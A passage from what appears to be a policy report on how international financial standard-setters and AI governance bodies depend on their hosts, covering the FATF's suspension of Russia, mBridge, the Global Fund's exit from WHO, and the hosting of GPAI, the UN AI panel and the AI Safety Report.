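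The OECD's action against Russia in March 2022 did not extend to the FATF, although the FATF's secretariat works at the OECD's headquarters and consists of OECD officials. The FATF's members restricted Russia's role in June 2022 but did not suspend its membership until 24 February 2023. If the OECD could decide who belonged to the FATF, Russia would probably have been suspended in March 2022. The delay is good evidence that the members made the decision themselves, although it doesn't rule out private pressure from the OECD.

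The FATF's members also chose a different kind of suspension. Russia cannot attend meetings or see documents, according to BusinessLIVE's *Financial Action Task Force suspends Russia due to Ukraine war* (2023), but it remains a member and must still apply the FATF's standards and pay its fees. It also keeps its full rights in the Eurasian Group, the regional body modelled on the FATF. In a statement repeated a year later, the FATF (2024) promised to consider at every plenary whether to lift or change the restrictions. The suspension was still in force in June 2026.

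The FSB's members avoided a formal decision on whether to suspend Russia. The FSB's list of members for March 2026 still has three seats for Russia, one for the finance ministry and two for the central bank, with a note that the Russian authorities have agreed not to participate "at present". This agreement covers both institutions, whereas the BIS's suspension applied only to the central bank. To keep Russia from participating, the FSB depends on Russia's continued consent, or on the BIS's control of the building if that consent ends.

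The BIS had more effect on the Basel Committee than on the FSB. The committee consists only of central banks and supervisors and relies on the BIS for everything. The FSB's members also include finance ministries, and the BIS has no relationship with them that it could suspend.

### The FATF's members outside the OECD

Russia was an extreme case, but the FATF has other members outside the OECD, including China, India, Singapore and South Africa. The OECD's members are mostly wealthy democracies, and their governments do not always agree with those of China or India. If the host's politics shaped the FATF, the members outside the OECD would be the most likely to suffer.

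There is little sign that the OECD's hosting has disadvantaged FATF members that are outside the OECD. A Singaporean was FATF president from 2022 to 2024. In June 2026 the plenary chose Vivek Aggarwal, a former head of India's delegation, as vice-president for the following year. The clearest disadvantage is the nationality rule that excluded these members' citizens from a junior post in the secretariat. Such a rule could matter if junior staff go on to write the FATF's drafts, but it gives the OECD no say in the plenary.

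The dispute over whether to blacklist Russia is stronger evidence. Ukraine wanted the FATF to blacklist Russia as well as suspend it. The blacklist names countries with gaps so serious that the FATF asks all other countries to take special precautions against them. A listing would have made it harder for Russian banks to deal even with countries that had not joined the sanctions.

The Kremlin responded by threatening, before the June 2023 plenary, to upend defence and energy deals with India and other partners unless they helped to block a listing, according to documents seen by Bloomberg and described in The Japan Times (2023). The members discussed a Ukrainian proposal again in October 2024 and did not adopt it. China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa opposed it, according to a Reuters report cited in *Russia avoids FATF's 'blacklist' despite Ukraine pressure* (O'Donoghue). None of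 the four belongs to the OECD.

Two years later, after the October 2026 plenary, the list still named only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). ПРАЙМ's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026) reports that Olga Polyakova, deputy governor of Russia's central bank, told a parliamentary committee that the bank is preparing for a FATF review in 2028.

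Most OECD governments supported Ukraine, and the OECD had cut its own ties with Russia in 2022. A few countries outside the OECD could still block a listing, because the FATF decides by consensus. The reports describe one member putting heavy pressure on others. Russia seems to have thought that India's government, not the OECD, would decide the outcome.

The absence of a scandal at the FATF is weak evidence that its host has no influence on technical matters that ministers never see, such as the wording of guidance or the choice of examples in a report. A host's influence would be more likely to show in these matters than in a decision to blacklist a large country, on which every government forms its own view.

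### The BIS's exit from mBridge

In October 2024 the BIS left Project mBridge, which it had supported for four years. The platform lets central banks pay one another across borders in digital versions of their own currencies. Most international payments pass through a chain of commercial banks and often involve dollars, which gives the United States a way to enforce sanctions. mBridge connects the central banks directly, so a payment does not have to go through an American bank.

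The central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates developed the platform with the BIS's Innovation Hub, a unit of more than 100 people that builds new financial technology with central banks. China supplied the platform's main technology. In January 2024 the Emirates' central bank used the platform to send 50 million dirhams, about $13.6 million, to China. In June the BIS announced that the platform was ready for real-world testing, invited commercial banks to join and added Saudi Arabia's central bank as a partner.

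The politics of mBridge changed in late October, when President Vladimir Putin proposed a "BRICS Bridge" at a summit in Kazan. The system would have used technology similar to mBridge's to make the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia, China and India, less dependent on the dollar. Central bankers and finance officials meeting in Washington that week discussed mBridge, including the option of shutting it down, according to unnamed people cited in *BIS Debates Ending Project Eyed by Putin to Undermine Dollar*, a Bloomberg report carried by Swissinfo just before the BIS left the project.

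Agustín Carstens, then the BIS's general manager, announced on 31 October that the BIS was leaving mBridge. In *The future of finance*, Carstens (2024) said it was leaving because, after four years, the partners could carry on by themselves, as had happened with other projects. He said that the BIS had "graduated out" and denied that the project had failed or that politics had played a part. He also denied that mBridge had been designed for the BRICS countries. But in the same answer he said that the platform was "many years away" from being ready to operate, and that countries under sanctions could not use the BIS's products.

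The rival explanation is that the BIS left because its most powerful shareholders did not want it to help build a way around the dollar. The timing supports this, since the BIS expanded the project in June and left in October, nine days after the Kazan summit opened. Gallucci (2024), in a Project Syndicate article, links Carstens's remarks to the geopolitical pressure that followed the summit and to growing tension in Western capitals over such technology.

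Carstens's account could be true. An innovation unit has to hand over its projects at some point, and partners can take over a system before it is ready for daily use. But his account does not explain why the BIS left that week. More likely, the BIS expected to leave eventually, and Putin's proposal made staying too damaging. No document has settled the matter, and the officials who described the discussions did so anonymously.

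If the rival explanation is right, the pressure came from worried Western central banks and finance ministries rather than from the BIS's own staff. Those banks and ministries had no direct power over a platform that belonged to China, Thailand and the Gulf states, but they could act through its host, the BIS, over which they had a great deal of influence. A host can therefore pass on pressure from countries that have no seat in the body it hosts.

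mBridge continued after the BIS left. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, puts its transaction volume at $55.49 billion, about 2,500 times the volume of the early pilots in 2022, with more than 95% of it in China's digital currency. The partners had their own money, staff and technology. A secretariat whose staff were on BIS contracts, and which had no assets of its own, would be in a much weaker position if the BIS withdrew.

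### American pressure on the Basel Committee's climate work

The Basel Committee's 2025 dispute over climate risk was mainly among its members. In 2023 the Committee had proposed that banks disclose the financial risks they face from climate change, such as losses on loans to businesses in flood-prone areas. This would have become part of "Pillar 3" of the Basel rules, the disclosure requirements meant to help investors judge how risky a bank is.

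By the time the Committee's oversight group met on 12 May 2025, the United States wanted the Committee to do less work on climate. *Basel Committee resists US pressure to downplay climate risk*, a Bloomberg report carried by American Banker and based on unnamed sources, says US officials supported a proposal to dissolve the Committee's climate task force, but the other central bank governors and heads of supervision rejected it. The report called this a "rare show of resistance" but added that the task force could become a bargaining chip later.

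The governors and heads of supervision also made concessions. After the meeting, the Basel Committee announced that the planned disclosures would be a voluntary framework "for jurisdictions to consider", and that its wider climate work would prioritise analysing how extreme weather affects financial risks. The Committee published the framework on 13 June. The law firm Mayer Brown expected it to have at best a minor effect in the United States and Europe (*Out With a Whimper*, 2025).

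Press accounts differed on who had won. *Global Banking Regulators Agree to Prioritize Climate Risk Work* (2025), a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, described an agreement to intensify work on climate risk despite American pushback. The experts quoted in *Policy Experts Fear Laxer Climate Rules Could Leave U.S. Markets Open*, from Inside Climate News, saw a retreat from binding rules and attributed it to pressure from US regulators.

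Both descriptions fit the result. The other members refused to let the United States abolish the task force, but they could not easily adopt a requirement that it opposed. Even a binding standard would have had limited value if American regulators had declined to apply it, since the Committee's decisions have no legal force. This gives a country with large banks more influence than its four seats out of 45 suggest.

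The BIS's money probably helped the members who resisted, because the American government does not pay for the secretariat and so could not threaten to cut its budget. In a body funded by fees, the largest contributor could have made that threat during the same meeting. But the American government could still ignore the standard, and the BIS could not protect the Committee from that.

### The charge of central bank bias

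Critics of the Basel arrangement argue more broadly that a bank owned by central banks should not host bodies that write rules for the whole economy. They say that hosting them there leads them to give more weight to central bankers' concerns and less to those of finance ministries, poorer countries and the public.

The chairs' backgrounds give this objection some support. All ten former chairs on the Basel Committee's published list came from central banks, eight from central banks in Europe and two from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The current chair is also a central banker. All five FSB chairs since 2009 held senior posts at central banks when they were appointed.

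The membership of the two bodies differs more. Central banks hold 29 of the Basel Committee's 45 seats, counting the European Central Bank's two seats and those of the monetary authorities of Hong Kong and Singapore. Bank supervisors hold the other 16, and no finance ministry has a seat. In the FSB, central banks are also the largest group but lack a majority, with 25 of the 57 national seats. Finance ministries hold 21 and other regulators 11.

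This can affect the content of a rule. If banks have to hold more capital, they are less likely to fail, but some loans may become more expensive. A central bank responsible for financial stability may care most about the first effect. A finance ministry also has to think about small firms that need credit and about taxpayers who might have to rescue a bank. Finance ministers have no representative in the room when the Basel Committee weighs these effects. Ministries and parliaments can still object when their country adopts the rule, but by then the Committee's members have usually spent years on the compromise and will be reluctant to reopen it.

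The BIS is harder to blame for the small role of poorer countries. The emerging and developing economies in the FSB are mostly large ones such as China, India and Brazil. The FATF's membership is similar, although the OECD hosts it and finance ministries are prominent in its work. Founding governments chose the members of all these bodies and kept the groups small.

The FATF has recently tried to give other countries more of a voice without making them members or giving them the right to block a decision. In February 2026 its plenary agreed on measures to increase the participation of its regional bodies (FATF 2026). In June it launched a consultative group for the chairs of those bodies, and Jamaica and Nigeria continued to take part as guests under their own flags. It also admitted as an observer the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing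 economies.

The public has few ways to take part in the FSB's work. In the year to March 2026, the FSB held one public consultation and received nine public responses. Its secretariat also hosted 14 events for about 170 industry participants and academics. The groups it met included trade unions and non-governmental organisations, but firms with a direct interest in financial rules can more easily afford to send specialists. A body in a finance ministry's building would have the same problem.

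Defenders of the BIS point out that consensus protects the minority. A finance ministry in the FSB can object to a draft, and the FSB's articles let a member withdraw from any decision that conflicts with its own laws or policies. This is a good answer to the fear that central banks will outvote everyone else, but it works less well for a ministry with few specialists. The FSB can take decisions by email, and silence counts as agreement once members have had a proper opportunity to object. A member that has no one to read a long technical draft before the deadline has, in effect, agreed to it. Consensus also lets a member block a proposal without giving it any way to put a new one on the agenda.

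The other defence is that the BIS's income keeps these bodies out of governments' budget disputes. The climate case suggests that this is valuable, because a government that disliked the work had no grant to withdraw. But it also makes the bodies less answerable to elected governments, since a parliament that wanted the Basel Committee to pay more attention to the cost of credit would have no grant to withdraw either. Whether this is good depends on whether politicians would be likely to use control over funding to correct mistakes or to protect their own banks. The case for denying them that control looks strong after a financial crisis in which governments had often been too lenient with their banks, but weaker when the rules impose large costs on people who had no part in writing them.

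The Basel Committee's bias towards central banks comes mostly from its membership. If the secretariat moved out of the BIS, central banks would still hold 29 of the 45 seats. A finance ministry that wanted a say in bank capital rules would need a seat, and the present members would have to agree to that.

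## What happens when a hosted body leaves or loses its host

A body that leaves its host has to replace every service the host supplied, often on a single day. The Basel Committee, the FSB and the FATF have never left their hosts, so the best evidence comes from bodies in health, environment and statistics. Two health funds left United Nations agencies at the start of 2009. An environmental fund has stayed inside the World Bank, and a small statistical forum had to raise money to keep its place at the OECD.

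### The steps of a separation

A separation usually has five steps, some of which overlap:

1. The body acquires legal personality so that it can sign contracts. The FSB already has it, but the Basel Committee would have to start here.
2. The body negotiates an agreement on immunity, tax and visas with the country where it has its office.
3. The host ends the staff's employment contracts and the body offers new ones, which each employee can refuse.
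4. The staff leave the host's pension scheme, and the body joins or creates another. The two schemes have to agree how much money moves with the staff.
5. The body sets up its own accounts, payroll and computer systems, then copies its records from the host's systems and checks them. Ideally it runs the old and new systems side by side for a few months to catch mistakes, and pays for both during that time.

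### The Global Fund leaves the World Health Organization

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria collects money from governments and private donors and gives grants to health programmes. It began in January 2002 as a foundation under Swiss law. The World Health Organization (WHO) employed its staff and supplied 33 administrative services, from payroll to security. When the Global Fund announced that it was leaving WHO, it said these services had allowed it to fund programmes within a year and that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary (Global Fund, 2008).

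By 2007 WHO employed 250 people who worked for the Global Fund. The Fund's *Report of the Finance and Audit Committee* (2007) gives "dual governance" as the main reason to leave WHO, because the Fund's board could not govern another organisation's staff. The FATF has a similar division of authority with the OECD. The Fund also wanted performance pay and a single salary scale, which were hard to introduce under UN employment rules. Its bookkeeping depended on WHO too, and its external auditors could not match the salaries WHO paid each month with the Fund's own staff records.

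WHO also wanted a change. It said the Fund had grown far beyond what either side expected in 2002, and that WHO would no longer make so many exceptions to its rules. The expected charge to the Fund for 2008 was $2.6 million, but WHO said its bill left out many services and could rise to about $5 million a year if the arrangement continued.

The board asked for a study of the alternatives in 2005 and decided in principle to leave in November 2006. The committee estimated the costs in April 2007:

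| $ million | One-off | Each year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employer's pension contributions lost (worst case) | 10.0 | |
| Computer systems | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Seven additional staff | | 1.1 |
| Security and travel | | 0.4 |
| Consultants | | 0.4 |
| Pension administration | | 0.2 |
| Tax refunds for Swiss and American staff | | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **12.5** | **3.5** |

WHO was charging $1.9 million in 2007, so independence looked $1.6 million a year more expensive. Staff living in France, across the border from Geneva, would also lose their tax exemption. The committee's paper proposed refunding their tax for three years, which would cost another $0.9 million a year.

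By November 2007 the estimated one-off cost of leaving had risen to $18.4 million, about 8% of the $240 million limit that the board later set for the 2009 operating budget, according to Aidspan's *GFO Issue 99*. Estimated running costs had risen to about $5 million a year, roughly what WHO expected to charge if the Fund stayed. Leaving therefore looked expensive mainly when compared with an earlier price that WHO no longer intended to offer. A body that receives free services from the BIS would have the same problem judging the cost of independence.

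### Pensions, payroll and the last six months

Pensions accounted for $12 million of the $18.4 million. Under the rules of the UN's joint pension fund, staff who left with less than five years of contributions lost the employer's share. About 90% of the Fund's staff had contributed for less than five years.

The Fund could have avoided the loss by joining the UN pension fund in its own right. But it might not have qualified as an international organisation, because it was a Swiss foundation with public and private backers. It would also have had to keep the UN salary scales. In November 2007 the board asked for a new pension scheme and set a deadline of 31 December 2008 for leaving WHO, according to the Global Fund's *Transition from Administrative Services Arrangement*.

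That left just over 13 months, and WHO's problems took up much of the time. In April 2008 the board accepted WHO's offer to keep providing human resources services, on WHO's pay scale, until September 2009. This would have given the Fund nine months after the separation to finish its own arrangements. In May, WHO said the plan was not technically feasible.

At the end of June, WHO moved to a new computer system and required the Fund to move with it, six months before the Fund was due to leave. WHO then failed to pay some of the staff's salaries and travel costs and renewed some contracts late. Some staff and suppliers were still waiting for money three months after the changeover began.

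The Global Fund's inspector general audited the preparations that summer and, in *Managing the risks involved in phasing out the Administrative Service Agreement* (2008), called the separation a "very high risk project". The Fund had less than six months to build the kind of computer system that normally takes one to three years. The same IT staff also had to handle WHO's new system, and they had no time to run the Fund's old and new systems side by side. If the new payroll was not ready, the Fund planned to pay people fixed amounts based on their past salaries and correct the errors later.

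Staff had to make decisions with little information. In a letter of 27 August, the Fund described their three options: transfer to the Fund, negotiate a departure, or leave under WHO's rules for abolished posts. The Fund promised that terms would be equivalent overall for those who transferred, but it had not settled the new pay and pension terms. It planned to send formal offers in mid-October and wanted answers by the end of November. The inspector general thought a large loss of staff was unlikely if the Fund kept to these dates.

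### The results of the Global Fund's exit

The Global Fund left WHO on schedule on 1 January 2009. Its board gained direct authority over the staff, and WHO continued to advise countries on their grant applications. But the new administration was far from finished. *The Five-Year Evaluation* (2010), the Fund's report to donors, shows that the secretariat still planned to introduce "mission-critical systems" during 2010, improve procurement and set up a system for managing staff performance.

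Independence may also have made it easier for the Fund to grow distant from its partners. Aidspan, which monitors the Fund, reported that evaluators found the Fund had become "a largely stand-alone entity". The evaluators linked the growth of its staff to the unwillingness of the Fund or its partners to pursue their partnership seriously. But the board had launched the evaluation in 2006, so the separation could not have caused much of what they found.

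The Fund took far longer to replace its legal protection than its payroll. As WHO employees, its staff could use a UN travel document, which made visas easier to obtain and served as evidence of immunity in more than 100 countries. They lost it when they left WHO. The Fund already had a headquarters agreement with Switzerland, signed in December 2004, and the United States also protected it. Elsewhere it had to persuade governments one by one to grant it legal protection.

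A multilateral agreement on the Global Fund's immunities dates from December 2009, but it took effect only in April 2019, when Senegal became the tenth country to ratify it (Global Fund 2019). In June 2023 the Fund began offering separate agreements to individual countries, because some countries could approve these more quickly. By April 2025, 30 countries had granted the Fund immunities, according to its *Annual Report on Privileges and Immunities*. Some negotiations had to restart when government officials changed, and one stalled as soon as the Fund's visiting team left.

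### Gavi leaves UNICEF

Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in the world's poorest countries, had two boards as well as a host. UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, had hosted its secretariat since 2000. A separate American charity, with its own board and staff, received donations and paid for vaccines.

In November 2007 the two boards decided to merge these functions into one Swiss foundation. They approved its statute the following February and expected to complete the transition by January 2009, according to a WHO paper. The foundation became the employer of the staff previously on UNICEF contracts.

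In June 2009, Gavi became the first organisation that Switzerland recognised under its Host State Act, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI becomes independent international institution under Swiss Host State Act* (2009). The recognition gave Gavi privileges and immunities similar to those of intergovernmental organisations in Switzerland. A country can therefore grant immunity to a resident body that has no founding treaty. The FSB, a Swiss association with no immunity of its own, could ask for similar treatment if it left the BIS.

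Gavi was still arranging basic services in November 2009, when its board authorised a bank account for procurement and appointed an independent auditor (Gavi (2009)). The Global Fund had signed its headquarters agreement four years before it left WHO, whereas Gavi's recognition came about five months after its target date for the transition. Signing the agreement before leaving, as the Global Fund did, was safer because a body that has already lost its host's protection is in a weak position to negotiate.

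In 2007 Norway and Switzerland were both considering a "business park" for health organisations in Geneva. The tenants would have shared services but kept their own boards and, in Norway's version, UN privileges and immunities. Sharing services this way could make independence cheaper for small bodies. The Global Fund and Gavi have shared a building in Geneva since 2018, but they are separate employers.

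### The Global Environment Facility stays at the World Bank

The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, became more independent without leaving its host. The World Bank started it in 1991 as a pilot programme with two UN agencies. Developing countries and environmental groups objected that the Bank dominated it, and independent evaluators of the pilot recommended a secretariat independent of the three agencies.

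Governments restructured the Global Environment Facility in 1994. They created a 32-member council, which appoints the chief executive, and required the secretariat to be "functionally independent". The World Bank continued to provide administrative support and employ the staff, so the facility did not need a new pension scheme or new immunities for them.

This reform dealt with the evaluators' main criticism but left a conflict of interest. The Bank holds the facility's money as trustee and also runs projects that the facility pays for. It competes with other agencies for these grants while employing the staff who review the proposals, although the council can supervise those staff. The BIS and the OECD do not have this conflict because they do not apply for grants from the bodies they host.

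### When the money runs out

A hosted body can also lose its host if the body can no longer pay. The International Forum on TOSSD, a statistical body at the OECD, faced this risk when its 2024 plan showed a funding gap of about €593,000 for 2026. The money in hand would have covered 63% of that year's budget, enough for about seven and a half months or roughly five of the 8.5 planned posts.

The hosting agreement for the International Forum on TOSSD covered three years, and the OECD's budget listed the forum as "time bound" to the end of 2026. The forum planned to review its funding in the second quarter of 2025, and its steering group would then decide what to do. The plan dates from May 2024, so it does not show whether the forum found the rest of the money.

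A review in mid-2025 would have given the staff at least six months' warning before 2026 began. That is useful for finding other jobs, but it is very little time to find another host. The forum's donors could have ended the arrangement by not renewing their contributions, even without a dispute with the OECD. A clause limiting the OECD's right to leave would not have protected the forum from this.

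### A foundation with its own income

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which the FSB founded in 2014, has its own income and staff and does not need a host. Firms buy its 20-character identification codes from approved issuers, which pass part of the fee on to the foundation.

The FSB nevertheless kept the right to appoint or remove directors at any time. The terms of its first appointees ended in June 2019, and the chair of the foundation's board now coordinates nominations. The FSB says it does not intend to use its right in the normal course of business. This right gives the FSB more formal control over the foundation's leadership than the BIS has over the FSB's, although the FSB does not fund the foundation.

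This model works because the foundation sells a code that regulators require many firms to have before they can trade, so demand is steady. A body that writes capital rules could not easily charge for them, because it wants every country to read and apply them. It could charge for a related service, such as certification or a register, but it would then have a financial interest in requiring firms to use that service.

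### What the three financial bodies would need to leave

The Global Fund and Gavi could leave because most of their money came from donors, not from their hosts. They could become employers under Swiss law, and the Swiss government was willing to protect them. None of the three financial bodies has all of these advantages. The FSB is a legal person, but the BIS supplies almost all its money. The FATF has its own income but would need a new legal form to employ staff. The Basel Committee would need both its own income and a new legal form.

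A standard-setter could probably avoid most of the Global Fund's long search for ratifications. The Fund needs immunity in many countries because it handles large grants and sends staff to dangerous places. A standard-setter needs it mainly where it has its office and holds its meetings.

The FSB would also have far fewer staff to move than the Global Fund. The Global Fund's pension estimate works out at about $48,000 for each of its 250 staff in 2007. At that rate, the FSB would need about $1.8 million for the 37 people on BIS contracts, although the BIS's pension rules may produce a very different figure. The cost of computer systems would not fall in proportion to staff numbers, because a payroll system needs testing however few people it pays.

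A standard-setter would find it harder to leave in other ways. A health fund can ask donors for money to save lives, but few governments or charities want to pay for a secretariat that drafts banking rules. Firms might offer to pay, but they would have a conflict of interest because they have to follow the rules. A standard-setter would also lose daily contact with the host's economists and the other secretariats there, which mattered less to bodies that mainly made grants.

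### Clauses for a hosting agreement

A hosting agreement should settle exit terms at the start, while both sides still want to cooperate. The table lists clauses that would have reduced the Global Fund's problems or would help a body in a similar position.

| Subject | Problem to avoid | Possible clause |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The body has too little time to build and test its systems | At least two years' notice from the host |
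| Staff | Employees have to choose before they know their new terms | Written offers at least six months before the transfer, with equivalent pay |
| Pensions | Short-serving staff lose the employer's contributions | Transfer of the full value, or the right to remain in the host's scheme |
| Data | The body cannot match the host's payroll with its own records | Regular copies of staff, financial and policy records in a usable format |
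| Services | The host withdraws an offer to continue payroll | A duty to continue essential services for up to a year after the exit, at an agreed price |
| Quality | Nobody can tell whether services have become worse | Service standards and yearly figures on performance |

The FSB's agreement with the BIS, whose current term ends in January 2028, requires only one year's notice. The Global Fund had slightly more than a year after its final decision, and had already spent two years on studies, but its inspector general still considered the timetable "extremely tight". The FSB is much smaller, but it would have to find new funding as well as new services. Two years' notice would be a safer minimum.

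A long notice period also costs the host money, because it must keep staff and office space available for a body that is leaving. The agreement could therefore require less notice from the hosted body than from the host. The hosted body would pay any costs the host could not avoid, such as the remaining rent on an office.

The clause on data matters because documents in the BIS's possession are inviolable under its agreement with Switzerland, so a Swiss court could not simply order the bank to hand over a departing body's files. The host's immunity could make the other clauses just as hard to enforce. The agreement should therefore send disputes to binding arbitration and include the host's advance consent to it. The agreement also needs a party that can bring a claim. If the hosted body has no legal personality, as is the case with the Basel Committee, one or more of its members would have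 to sign.

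## Who hosts international AI bodies now

Five international AI initiatives were operating or in preparation in late 2026, and none was yet a standard-setter. The OECD hosts the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The UN Secretariat serves a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The British government supports both the International AI Safety Report and a network of national AI institutes. China is setting up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai under a treaty.

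### GPAI and the OECD

GPAI began in 2020 as a forum for governments and outside experts to work together on AI policy. The OECD hosted its secretariat under a memorandum with Canada and France, and research centres in Montreal and Paris supported its experts. Like the FATF, GPAI had its own governing bodies and charged its members for the secretariat.

The memorandum was due to end in December 2023, and members failed to agree on a new one. GPAI (2024) gives no reason for this in a concept note on its future. The members extended the hosting by six months, to 30 June 2024. A working group, initially of 18 members, met five times to look for a lasting solution. It offered two options: GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could merge with the OECD's own work on AI. GPAI's executive council chose the merger in March.

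The council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. The hosting arrangement then had two days left. GPAI announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3–4 July, and the OECD (2024) put the combined membership at 44 countries.

The merger made GPAI cheaper for its members, which had been contributing €54,000 each to the secretariat. Countries that pay into the OECD's core budget now owe no separate fee, and the others pay €20,000 a year. The OECD had 38 members at the time, which leaves six countries to pay the fee. OECD members therefore bear nearly all the cost, since the six would together contribute €120,000, less than the average cost of one employee at the TOSSD forum, which the OECD also hosts.

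Members outside the OECD were also promised "equal footing" in all GPAI decisions. The concept note adds that arrangements were under way to let nationals of every member compete for secretariat jobs, which is not always possible at the FATF.

In return, GPAI gave up its separate secretariat and the final say over its budget. Its plenary approves a budget by consensus, but that budget then becomes part of the OECD's, which OECD members adopt. India, for example, can block a budget in GPAI's plenary but has no vote at the OECD. Before the text went to ministers, one member asked for clearer wording on equal footing and budget oversight.

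National governments still fund their own research centres, which now include one in Tokyo, so Canada could close the Montreal centre without asking any other member. Each centre has a seat on the steering group, which prepares decisions, but is only an observer in the plenary, which makes them. A centre can run projects outside GPAI's work programme, but must find the money elsewhere and publish under a separate brand.

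GPAI's secretariat is less exposed to a single government than the centres are. It continues as long as the OECD keeps the work in its two-year programme, and it has no separate hosting agreement that could expire. But the concept note has no exit clause either. If the OECD cut its AI work, GPAI would have no notice period and no employees or budget of its own.

### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance are part of the UN, so they don't need a hosting agreement. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Panel writes one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report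 may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue brings governments and other groups together for up to two days a year. Neither body deals with military AI.

The Panel's members are not UN staff, and the resolution bars UN employees from joining. The UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities protects experts on missions for the organisation, a category that probably includes the Panel's members.

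The Assembly gave the two bodies no budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources", so the Secretariat has to take staff time from other work or borrow it from elsewhere in the UN system. Three UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the Panel, according to the Inquirer.

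The resolution also invites voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, for example to pay for travel from developing countries. An AI company could therefore help fund a panel that assesses the risks of its products, though all contributions must be public.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in July 2026, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The General Assembly had scheduled it for Geneva, alongside the International Telecommunication Union's annual AI summit, and chose New York for the 2027 session. The chairs of the New York meeting will try to get governments to agree on priorities for AI governance. Magliveras expects little from this, because the UN is not discussing an AI treaty and these bodies cannot make binding law.

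Both bodies could be short-lived. In its 2027–28 session, the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for them, and may decide whether to continue them. It appointed the Panel's members only in February 2026, so it could close the Panel before their terms end.

No country asked for a vote on the Panel's founding resolution, but the United States objected strongly when the Assembly voted on the members on 12 February 2026, as LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The US representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and called the selection of members "nontransparent".

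The Assembly approved the members anyway by a large majority. In the FATF or the FSB, one objection could have stopped an appointment. The United States has more power over the Panel's funding than over its membership, because it is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget. If it paid late or paid less, the Secretariat would have fewer existing resources to share with the Panel, so the Panel's support could fall without a vote. There is no public sign that this has happened.

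### The AI Safety Report and its secretariat in London

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. World leaders called for such a report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts.

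The International AI Safety Report lists 14 people in its secretariat. Nine are from the UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading AI systems. The other five are from Mila, a Montreal research institute with which the Report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, is affiliated. The British Crown owns the copyright, and enquiries go to the department. The British government presumably pays its nine staff and covers much of the other cost. Most of the writers have posts at universities or research organisations.

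The Report has no legal personality, and a publication hardly needs it. The Crown's open licence lets anyone reuse the text, so past editions would remain available if Britain withdrew. A new edition would be harder to produce because the secretariat would lose almost two thirds of its listed staff. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in a foreword that Britain "remains committed" to international partnerships and to the institute, but this does not bind a future government.

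Britain has much less control over the content. The writers had full discretion over it, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for it. An advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN gives only technical feedback. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American institutions.

The second edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems, while the first also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The British institute had also narrowed its work. In a review of 2025, it wrote that its change of name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute reflected a move to a "more focused remit".

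The host's priorities may have influenced the Report's, but the timing alone is weak evidence of British influence. Bengio instead attributes the change to extensive consultation and a wish to complement the UN's new Panel. The second reason is plausible, since the Panel has a much broader subject.

### The network of AI institutes

The British institute also coordinates an international network of government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the OECD (2026), the British institute was the first of its kind and a model for several others.

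The members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became "Network Coordinator". The UK government's press release on the changes mentions no charter, budget, separate secretariat or end date for Britain's role. The network seems to work much as the Basel Committee would without the BIS. National institutes send their own people and presumably pay for them.

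The press release attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade press noted that the name no longer included "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). UKTN (2025), a British technology news site, pointed out that Britain's institute had dropped the word from its name that February to signal a focus on national security. The US Commerce Department had also dropped it in June, when it renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

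No public document shows that London or Washington demanded the new name, but the network would have struggled to keep a word that two of its most influential members had dropped. Of the five cases, the renaming is the best example of national policy affecting how an international AI body describes its purpose. The effect on its work is less clear, because the members were comparing methods for testing AI before the change.

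Cuts to the British institute would affect both the network and the Report. The network could recover more easily, since another member could take over as coordinator and the other nine would still have their own staff. But a member that leaves takes its expertise with it, and the announcement does not require members to give notice.

### WAICO in Shanghai

China chose to set up WAICO by treaty, an option the founders of the FSB had decided against. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. President Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

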